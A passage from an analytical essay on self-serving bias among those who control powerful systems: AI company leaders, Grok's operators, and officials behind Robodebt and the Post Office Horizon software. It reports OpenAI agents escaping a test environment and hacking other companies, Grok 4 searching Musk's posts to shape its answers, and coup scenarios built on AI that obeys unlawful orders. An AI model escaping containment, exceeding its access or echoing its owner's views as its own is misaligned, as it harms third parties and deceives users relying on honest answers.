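On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so the trial did not settle which side was right. Musk had argued that his claim fell within the three-year limit because the breach was not complete, or he was not aware of it, until 2023, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. His lawyer said they would appeal. The verdict removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public, but it is not evidence of whether the company's leaders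 were sincere or had judged the public interest well.

The order in which the founders reached their conclusions would be better evidence. Suppose that, both before and after anyone discussed who would own shares, they had privately estimated how much a nonprofit could raise. If the estimate fell once shares were on offer, with no new facts about donors, that would suggest motivated reasoning. If it was low from the start, it would be more plausible that they were sincere. Their private comments about other AI laboratories that took investors' money would also help, since they had nothing to gain from excusing those laboratories.

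### Calls for a slower pace

In 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies began to ask for limits on their own industry. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for the most powerful models like those for aircraft, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman had long favoured fast progress, but after this he said that the industry might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On one Saturday in September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

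Amodei went further in his November plan. He called for laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, for outside evaluators working inside the companies, and for limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. He suggested, for example, waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next. He still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading on the same day for strict limits.

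David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). This can happen through fixed costs. If testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take up 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 10 per cent at one with $500 million. Amodei's June proposal would have spared small developers by covering only models above a threshold of computing power, but a well-funded newcomer could still cross it.

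Karpf's criticism is closer to Mill's claim, because he thinks Amodei is sincere. In Karpf's view, good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways", and Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, since they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. Karpf also observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares.

One reasonable reply is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, so even a completely selfless developer would want limits that apply to everybody. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. At least one decision that hurt the company is public. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply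 chain risk.

The difficulty is that most of the known facts fit either reading:

| What happened | Self-serving reading | Sincere and well-informed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic asked for limits on all leading developers | It can keep its lead while rivals accept the same restrictions | Slowing down alone would not make the world safer |
| The plan would spread practices that Anthropic already follows | Rivals would have to pay for what Anthropic has already bought | People adopt what they think works and then recommend it |
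| Companies that were behind Anthropic also backed a slower pace | Established companies all gain if it is harder for newcomers to catch up | Dangerous incidents persuaded people with competing interests |

Only a conflict between Anthropic's interests and its stated principles could show which of them guides the company. For example, outsiders could identify a rule that would reduce risk but burden Anthropic more than its rivals, and see whether the company supported it. Another test would come if every company accepted limits and Anthropic then fell behind. If its leaders had sincerely judged that slower progress was best for everyone, they should still think so after losing the lead.

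### The leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on AI.

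Safety advocates accused the company of wanting rules too weak to restrain anyone, nearly the reverse of Sacks's later complaint about Amodei's stricter November plan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Anthropic's version set no standards for outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. It required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that it did not require the same for the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

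The accusation of self-interest explains very little if strict and weak proposals both count as evidence for it. It is more useful when critics compare the draft with what Amodei had already said he wanted. In June he had suggested that either a government agency or private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government" should test models. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. By October, the draft omitted the inspection of evaluators and gave developers very strong protection. Either self-serving bias or an attempt to win votes in Congress would produce a change like this.

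Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to fear arbitrary decisions, because the government had just punished it over military uses of AI. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch" and is now protecting itself. The experience taught Anthropic something about how officials might misuse a power to block models, but it also gave the company a stronger interest in limiting that power, so it supports both readings.

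*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft bill put the company's existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and was not everything it wanted. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it.

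In December, Amodei replied to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who had argued that Anthropic should now be judged by what it does. Amodei said that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to get a law passed, but he accepted responsibility for the mistakes. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 凤凰网, contrasts his not reading the draft with his part in a 2024 California bill, for which he had personally written several possible alternatives.

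If Amodei did not read the draft, it is poor evidence of what he believes. It may still show another way a company's interests can shape its idea of good policy. A leader approves a broad goal, employees fill in the details, and each makes a defensible choice that happens to suit the company. In Köbis and colleagues' experiment, the people who set a dial towards profit also did not work out the details themselves, though they knew what the dial was for.

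Anthropic's internal discussions could show whether its staff thought self-certified evaluators would serve the public or only the company. Researchers could also give the same draft to policy staff at several AI companies and tell a randomly chosen half that a competitor wrote it. If Anthropic's staff judged the draft more harshly when told a rival wrote it, that would suggest bias in favour of their own company.

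### Employees with a stake and little power

In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,224 signatures at that point, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

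Self-interest could explain some of this support, since a request for better tools lets the signatories express concern without giving up their pay or shares. But they work closely with the systems and may see dangers before the public does. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could ask employees in private whether they would support a slowdown that cut the value of their own shares by a stated amount.

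Most of the letter's signatories have a financial stake in AI but little authority to decide what their companies do. Comparing their views with those of their bosses would come closer to testing amplification than comparing developers with the public, but the letter doesn't allow that comparison. Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed, and Willison's list includes Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Employees who disagreed didn't sign, so the signatures can't show how common the view was at any level.

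### Warnings about extreme power

Some of the same leaders warn that AI could give a much smaller group of people far more power. In his June essay, Amodei describes the risk of a "surprise seizure of power" by someone who uses AI to get around democratic oversight. His example is an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders that trained soldiers might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue similarly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that would-be dictators have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems that replaced those people would remove their chance to refuse.

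This would be an extreme case of the weak correction in Mill's claim, because a ruler with a distorted idea of the common good would no longer have to persuade an army or a civil service to go along with it. These forecasts are about systems that people might build, and they don't show that today's AI leaders are biased.

Where each leader sees the danger is more telling. Altman fears that a handful of companies or people will control AI, but he also thinks excessive fear of the technology could bring this about, because frightened people will trade liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears*, takes this as a reference to Amodei. Wheatley also mentions the dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic had never released one, while Nvidia, which sells the chips such models run on, argued that US companies should.

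Each of these positions suits the company that holds it. But leaders' beliefs can shape their company's products as well as be shaped by them, and some of the leaders' statements go against their interests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, another essay from 2026, Amodei included AI companies among those who might misuse powerful AI to take control. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This is a real concession, although the company can rewrite the document.

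### Whether a model has interests of its own

Developers also have to judge whether their models could be conscious or feel pain. If so, the models might have moral status, meaning their interests would count for their own sake. An impartial judge would then have to include those interests in the common good. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) considered whether a model's statements about itself could be useful evidence of moral status, and argued that developers have incentives to bias those statements in either direction. For example, a company that sells AI companions might gain if its models seem to have feelings, while a company that runs millions of copies on tedious work might prefer that its models deny having them.

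Whether AI systems could be conscious is open to wide interpretation. In one survey that Perez and Long cite, only 3 per cent of consciousness scientists ruled out machine consciousness now or in the future, and more than two-thirds answered "yes" or "probably yes". A model's statements about itself are a weak check on its developer's view, because the people who rate its answers during training can reward it for claiming feelings or for denying them. The developer therefore partly shapes the evidence it would need to consult. Perez and Long suggest training models to answer many questions about themselves that have known answers, and removing the incentives that bias their other answers. This would not show whether a developer's own opinion was biased, but it would make a convenient opinion harder to defend.

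### Testing the developers themselves

No study appears to have measured amplification among AI developers. The surveys compare groups that differ in knowledge and outlook as well as in power, and the disputes involve a few people whose private beliefs are mostly unknown.

A direct test could use invented policies. Researchers would describe each policy to employees of several AI companies, and randomly vary whether it would help or hurt their own company compared with its rivals. The effect on the public would stay the same. Participants would then rate, in private, how good the policy was for everyone affected, from 0 to 100. The measure of interest is

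amplification = (rating if it helps − rating if it hurts) among executives − (rating if it helps − rating if it hurts) among other staff

In an invented example, executives might give average ratings of 70 and 52, while other staff give 62 and 54. The bias would be 18 points among executives and 8 among other staff, a difference of 10 points.

Executives usually own more shares, so such a study would have to compare them with employees who had about as much to lose. There are also very few executives. If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 and each person rated one policy, a study with 60 executives and 600 other employees would have a standard error of about 5.4 points and could easily miss a true difference of 10. Asking everyone about several policies would help. Executives may also have differed from other employees before they were promoted, and the best way to check would be to question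 the same people before and after a promotion.

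## Operators who control deployed systems

Disputes about AI companies are often about effects that nobody can observe yet. Once a system is in use, outsiders can compare what its controllers said about it with what it did, and a public inquiry can sometimes obtain their private emails. For Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, the evidence is mainly users' tests and company statements. Official inquiries have examined two older systems in much more depth: Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon software. Robodebt applied a fixed formula and Horizon kept accounts, so neither was AI in today's sense. But in both cases, people with power over others kept relying on the system's output after they had reason to doubt it.

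### Grok's instructions on South Africa

Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on X, the social network Musk also controls. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), Musk has tried to make Grok challenge what he considers the tech industry's "woke" orthodoxy on race, gender and politics. xAI presents Grok as a "truth-seeking" AI, so by the company's account, the public gains honest answers. The company also gains a selling point, and Musk may gain a wider audience for his opinions.

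Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had previously accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people".

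Within about two days, xAI reversed the change and blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reported. But the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), so its controls had apparently failed twice in about three months.

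The message matched Musk's opinion, but that doesn't show that he ordered it. An employee might have wanted to please him, or might have shared his view and acted alone. xAI didn't defend the change as good for the public. If its account is accurate, someone changed Grok's responses to X users without authorisation. That is a serious weakness in the company's controls, but it is poor evidence that anyone had a distorted view of the common good.

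### Looking up the owner's opinion

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The model searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Hamas" or "Gaza". According to The Decoder, other users saw similar behaviour on abortion and US immigration, although the model had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

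xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, was that the model had worked this out for itself. When someone asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also had the information that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI said this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI. It changed the prompt and promised a fix to the underlying model.

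The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Other chatbots also have information about who built them, so this information alone doesn't explain why Grok 4 treated its owner's views as its own. The promised fix suggests that part of the cause lay in training. For example, staff who rated the model's answers might have preferred ones that agreed with Musk, without anyone intending this result. The published prompts can't rule that out because they contain the model's instructions, not its training history.

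A user who wanted an independent view from Grok 4 could receive Musk's instead, without anyone having decided that his opinions were good for everyone. If Musk had asked it a contested question, it might have searched his posts and given him his own view as a second opinion. That would make it even less useful as a check on his judgment than an assistant that merely flatters.

On both occasions xAI responded to the evidence within days. Anyone could read Grok's posts or repeat Willison's test, and the company had little to lose by changing a prompt. The officials behind Robodebt had much more to lose by admitting a mistake, and they took years to do so.

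### How Robodebt created debts

Australians who receive welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight. In 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, began comparing these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. The system divided each annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. If the average was higher than the amount reported, the department demanded repayment unless the person could show that they had not under-reported their income.

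Suppose, with invented figures, that a student receives benefits for the first half of the year and truthfully reports no income. The student then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns $26,000 in the second half. The system averages this over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden $13,000 while receiving benefits. If every dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents, the system calculates a debt of $6,500, although the student owes nothing.

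The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and in 2020 the government settled with the victims for $1.2 billion.

No single person controlled Robodebt. The Department of Human Services designed and ran it, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, put the proposal to a Cabinet committee, which approved it in March 2015. The government expected to save about $1 billion. None of these people would keep that money, but officials had careers and reputations to protect. They presented the scheme as a way to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments. Recipients had no say in how it worked and might have to find records from as far back as 2010 to defend themselves.

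In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised officials that using averages to calculate benefits might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the scheme's accuracy and legality. Human Services paused it in January 2017 but resumed it after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepted in April that it was lawful. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were not lawful.

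### What the officials knew and believed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. A deputy then examined thousands of documents and heard 39 witnesses in private. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the results.

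| Person | Position | Royal Commission's conclusion in 2023 | Anti-corruption finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet proposal left out averaging and did nothing about it | Deliberately misled Social Services, but perhaps not Cabinet |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to |
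| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt; may have drafted a misleading reply honestly |
| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice and later overstated the case for the scheme | Not corrupt; believed what she told her superior |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Knew that Cabinet was receiving a misleading proposal and later stopped a critical report | Not corrupt; a deputy probably stopped the report without her |
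| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | Let Cabinet be misled by not asking an obvious question | Not corrupt; relied on his departments |

Withnell and Wilson are the clearest examples of concealment, but even their cases don't show that they thought the scheme was wrong. In February 2015, Withnell told officials at Social Services that there would be no averaging, although he knew it would be central to the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it possible that colleagues had already persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law. If so, he lied about how the scheme worked while believing it was lawful.

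Wilson said Human Services had assured her in 2015 that it would not use averaging. She learned in January 2017 that it was. Her department's lawyers then advised that averaging as a "last resort" was lawful, which eased her doubts. About a month later, she left the 2014 legal advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman, then approved a second reply that falsely implied Human Services had changed the scheme to meet her department's concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had reason to fear censure for letting the scheme go ahead. She too may have thought the scheme lawful by then, and hidden its history to protect herself.

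The deception may have misled honest people elsewhere. In January 2017, Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, thought there was a legal problem and recommended a full review by outside lawyers. By July she considered the question resolved, partly because the Ombudsman had accepted the scheme. But the Ombudsman had accepted it after receiving Wilson's misleading replies. Musolino may therefore have changed her mind because she trusted a report based on bad information, even though the change alone could look like motivated reasoning.

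The National Anti-Corruption Commission found it hard to believe that she had secretly thought the scheme unlawful, because in June 2018 she recommended inviting the Ombudsman to review it again. Her recommendation is good evidence that she was sincere, but weaker evidence that she was impartial. She seems to have expected a favourable answer, since the benefits she listed included confirming that the system was legal and correcting public "misconceptions". The investigators also inferred that she had been afraid to give unwelcome advice to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, and this fear could have kept her quiet without changing her opinion.

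The best evidence of motivated reasoning is in the legal arguments that kept the scheme going. Human Services maintained that it had averaged incomes as a last resort for years. That was true, but staff had done so only after investigating a case by hand and failing to find enough information, whereas Robodebt averaged incomes automatically when someone failed to respond. The department's lawyers also relied on a supposed principle that an official may decide on the best evidence available at the time. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, no such principle exists, but a similar one does: officials ordinarily have no duty to make their own inquiries. That principle might justify refusing a new claim that lacks evidence, but not cutting a benefit without good reason to think the person isn't entitled to it.

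Both arguments were based on a real practice or rule, stretched in the direction that suited the department, and John Stuart Mill thought partly true arguments were especially dangerous. But ignorance could produce the same mistakes. The investigators criticised the compliance staff for "profound ignorance" of social security law, and even Musolino's superior, an experienced government lawyer, did not notice that the supposed principle was wrong. To distinguish ignorance from bias toward the department, researchers could check whether the same lawyers made similar mistakes when the error hurt their department, since ignorance should produce mistakes in both directions.

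A third episode looks more like caution about publicity. In 2017, Human Services hired the consultants PwC to review the scheme. PwC had almost finished a written report when someone at the department told the firm not to deliver it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Golightly had most likely made this decision, because she feared the report would leak or be released under freedom of information law. PwC had already presented much the same findings to the responsible minister under Cabinet secrecy, so the officials who attended had heard about the scheme's errors. Stopping the report kept those errors from the public.

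Morrison's case depends on how much a minister should check. In February 2015, he signed a brief that said the scheme would need new legislation. A month later, the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that this was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio, and that ministers had to rely on their departments to get through the work. If that is right, he had so much to decide that he didn't know what he was deciding, which is different from the biased judgment Mill described.

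The investigators added that a minister who suspected deception would have spoken up, because he would have foreseen the scandal when the deception came out. This argument is weak, because the risk of discovery did not deter Withnell and Wilson.

The two inquiries reached different conclusions about several people from largely the same documents. Much of the new evidence was testimony given up to ten years after the events by people whose reputations were at stake. The inquiries also asked different questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether someone had behaved corruptly. A sincere belief that suits one's department isn't corrupt, so clearing someone of dishonesty doesn't rule out self-serving bias.

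Bernard Murphy, the judge in the victims' class action, called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew it was unlawful. He recalled a saying that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation. Motivated reasoning falls between the two, because people make an honest mistake that they would have noticed sooner if it had disadvantaged them.

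### The Post Office and its branch managers

The Post Office, which the British government owns, used the Horizon software for its branches' accounts. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally trusted the software over the subpostmaster and demanded repayment or prosecuted. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters faced wrongful prosecution. The public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

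The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. It covers compensation and the human impact of the scandal, and includes 17 first-hand accounts (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Williams concluded that senior people at the Post Office ought to have realised that Horizon had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction" that its figures could always be trusted (Payne, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, 2025).

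That conclusion doesn't settle what each manager believed. A manager who should have known about the faults might have known and lied, been careless, or seen the evidence and found a reason to dismiss it. Williams plans five more volumes on the history of Horizon. Williams (2026) said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the volumes were still some months from completion and that he had begun sending warning letters to the people he expected to criticise. Those people can respond before he publishes, so his criticisms may change.

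Even without those volumes, an example with invented figures can show how trust in the software could sustain itself. Suppose the Post Office finds 10 dishonest subpostmasters a year before it installs new software and 60 a year afterwards. Someone who assumes the software is accurate will conclude that it exposes 50 thieves a year whom the old system missed. Someone who allows for faults will wonder why theft has apparently risen sixfold. The first person can treat each new shortfall, and each conviction, as further proof that the software works.

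The Post Office also had more to lose with every prosecution. Admitting a fault early on would have meant paying for repairs and returning some money. After hundreds of prosecutions, it also meant accepting that the organisation had helped convict innocent people. Cognitive dissonance gives a manager who approved those prosecutions a motive to keep believing in Horizon. However, a manager who had privately stopped believing in it would have the same motive to keep quiet, so we can't tell from the motive alone whether a manager was sincere.

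Institutional loyalty is another explanation. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised in 2025 and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" (Post Office, 2025). Someone who joined ten years into that period would have found an official position already in place. They might have defended it because colleagues they respected did, without weighing the evidence themselves or gaining anything from the prosecutions.

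Internal records could help separate these explanations. If managers discussed faults with one another while telling a court there were none, that would be concealment. If lawyers advised against writing about faults, the lack of written discussion might reflect legal caution, whatever the managers privately thought. Motivated belief would be more likely if managers had read reports of faults and, even in private, demanded far stronger proof of a software error than of a theft. If the reports never reached them, the managers were ignorant, although someone else may have deliberately withheld the reports.

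### What case histories leave open

Grok, Robodebt and Horizon are famous because something went wrong. Governments rarely hold inquiries into a scheme that a department's lawyer stopped in time, even if a powerful official had wanted it to go ahead. A collection of scandals therefore can't show how often concentrated control leads to error. Suppose that researchers could follow 200 automated systems, with these invented results:

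| Invented result | Serious failures among 100 systems with concentrated control | Serious failures among 100 systems with shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated control makes no difference | 10 | 10 |
| Concentrated control makes failure more likely | 10 | 2 |

Each of the ten failures under concentrated control might involve a confident official who ignored warnings. Without the second column, however, these cases can't show whether such officials do more damage when they hold most of the decision rights.

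The scandals also mix conditions that an experiment would separate. Robodebt's officials had a financial target, a tight timetable, weak critics and little knowledge of the relevant law, and any of these might have been enough to cause the error. Control of Robodebt was also less concentrated than control of Grok. Two departments, a minister, a Cabinet committee and the Ombudsman all had a part in it, and several of them relied on somebody else to have checked the law, so one could also use Robodebt to argue that shared control is dangerous.

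Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether Robodebt's officials were unusually dismissive of warnings. Officials receive warnings about sound schemes too, but readers who know that income averaging was unlawful will notice every warning in the files and may wonder how anyone could have missed them. To make that judgment, researchers would need to know how the same officials treated warnings that turned out to be wrong.

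Researchers could compare Robodebt with the other 50 proposals in the same portfolio submission. They could identify every proposal that lawyers had doubted at an early stage and check how often the doubts were missing from the version ministers received. If the doubts disappeared more often when the expected savings were large, that would be evidence that the stake mattered. To test whether the right to decide also mattered, researchers would have to compare proposals that one department could push through alone with proposals that had similar expected savings but needed another department's agreement.

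For Horizon, a good comparison would be the branches that the Post Office ran with its own employees, where it had to bear unexplained losses itself and could not demand the money from subpostmasters. If managers blamed the software more often in those branches, despite similar evidence, their reading of the evidence probably depended on who would pay. Researchers could also look for companies that used faulty accounting software but could not bring prosecutions themselves. If those companies recognised the faults sooner, that would suggest the power to prosecute made a difference, although they might differ from the Post Office in other ways.

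Grok allows a more exact test, because researchers can put the same question to several models on the same day. They could choose topics on which Musk has publicly changed his position, and measure how far each model's answers agree with his new view, from 0 to 100, before and after the change. The owner's influence would be

(Grok after − Grok before) − (other models after − other models before)

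In a hypothetical example, Grok's agreement rises from 50 to 65 while the average for other companies' models rises from 50 to 55. News that affected every model could explain 5 points of Grok's rise, and Grok's connection to Musk could explain the other 10. Researchers would need to test several topics, because new versions of a model can also change its answers for unrelated reasons.

Even a clear result would measure Musk's influence on Grok, not whether he had mistaken his own view for an impartial one. To study that, researchers could show pairs of unlabeled answers from different models to people at xAI and to outsiders from across the political spectrum, and ask which answer in each pair was more neutral. If the people with the most control over Grok were the most likely to rate answers favoring Musk's side as more neutral, amplification would be one possible explanation. To rule out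 selection, the researchers would have to question the same people before and after a promotion.

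## Checks that could correct the distortion

Robodebt ran for years even though several bodies could have challenged it, so adding people who could object is not enough. A useful check has to change at least one of the four conditions in Mill's claim: the controllers' stake, their room for interpretation, the weak correction they face, or their unequal right to decide.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

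In 23 of the 49 pairs in the injury-case experiment, the students listed the weaknesses of their own case after reading that disputants often overlook such weaknesses and so are surprised by the judge's ruling. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26, and their average legal costs were about half as high.

With the exercise, the two sides' guesses at the award differed by $4,676, about $17,000 less than without it. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there were so few pairs, and the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly $3,000 to $31,000.

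Warning people about the bias had made no difference in earlier experiments, so looking for weaknesses itself seems to matter. Babcock and colleagues think that people neglect unwelcome evidence unless they deliberately focus on it. They cite similar results for other errors. For example, people became less overconfident about their predictions after listing arguments against them.

The students also said what settlement would be fair, but the reported results cover only their guesses at the award. The exercise may have improved their forecasts without changing their sense of fairness. The students had equal rights, and a judge would rule if they failed to agree, whereas a chief executive who decides alone may face no ruling.

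An AI company could easily copy the exercise by asking managers to list the weaknesses in their case for releasing a model. It would probably have to keep the lists private, as Babcock and colleagues did, or the managers might write them to impress a regulator. The wording could also matter, because asking managers to justify a release might only entrench their views, as a similar request seemed to do with the Danish politicians.

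### Setting a rule before knowing what it will cost

People had less opportunity to favour themselves when they learned their side late in the injury case, or when they chose an AI helper's principle before they knew their own field. But people making real decisions usually know their own position already. Babcock and colleagues point out that people in a road accident know from the start which of them was the victim.

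An AI company always has a stake in decisions about its own models, but it can set a rule before it knows how the rule will affect it. Suppose a company decides in January to delay any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities, and in June its new model scores 53. Managers might otherwise sincerely conclude that 53 is harmless, since nobody can say exactly where the danger begins. The rule requires them to delay the model or openly change the threshold.

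From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will similarly require large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify models that could cause a catastrophe. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This narrows the room for interpretation after the test results arrive, but not when the company writes the framework. A company that expects it will want to release its models may choose a lenient threshold, much as Neuber's participants leaned towards principles that suited them.

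### Answering to people whose views are unknown

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that accountability could improve judgment, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People were most likely to be self-critical if they learned they would be accountable before they formed an opinion and did not know the audience's views. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular outcome.

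The experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* tested an explanation for these differences. It predicted how people would respond in three situations:

- They know what the audience thinks and have not committed themselves: they move towards the audience's view, which takes little effort.
- They don't know what the audience thinks and have not committed themselves: they consider several sides and try to anticipate objections.
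- They have already committed themselves: they put their effort into defending their position.

Much of the accountability AI leaders face falls into the first or last of these situations. A chief executive who answers to investors knows that they want the company to grow. At a public hearing after an accident, the executive is asked to explain a decision the company has already made. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that the helpful ones take patience to design. For accountability to help, he said, people have to respect the audience and must not feel pressured to justify what they have already said or done.

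Tetlock had earlier singled out Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" for further research, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his work. In this arrangement, people from different parts of an organisation hold a structured and balanced debate while the leaders keep their own views to themselves. This would hinder the flatterers Mill worried about, because they can't agree with an opinion they haven't heard. It would be harder to use under an AI executive who has published long essays on what the company should do, because staff could already know the executive's views.

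Evidence from working professionals is less encouraging than the best laboratory results. *Do the Right Thing* studied staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to. Hall (2015), reviewing the wider field, thought that much about accountability was still unknown.

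Someone who anticipates objections may notice a bias or just prepare a better defence of it, so even the successful experiments don't show that accountability makes people fairer.

Visibility is less demanding than requiring people to explain themselves. It reduced abuse in Hoeft and Mill's experiment, but it may only make people protect their reputations.

### The argument for an equal say

Accountability leaves the right to decide where it is. Some philosophers think that the right itself should be shared. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano defends democracy partly on the ground that everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests. In outline, his argument is:

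1. Decisions for a whole society affect people with different interests and backgrounds.
2. People understand their own interests better than other people's, and their ideas of fairness tend to favour those interests.
3. If a few people decide, their mistakes will therefore tend to harm everyone else, even if they are sincere.
4. People disagree about justice, and nobody can expect the others to accept one person's view as the unbiased one. An equal say treats everyone as an equal in a way that all of them can see.

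This argument depends only on Madison's hypothesis that having a stake in a decision biases a person's judgment. It would hold even if power did not increase that bias, because a small group with an ordinary bias would still be deciding for everyone.

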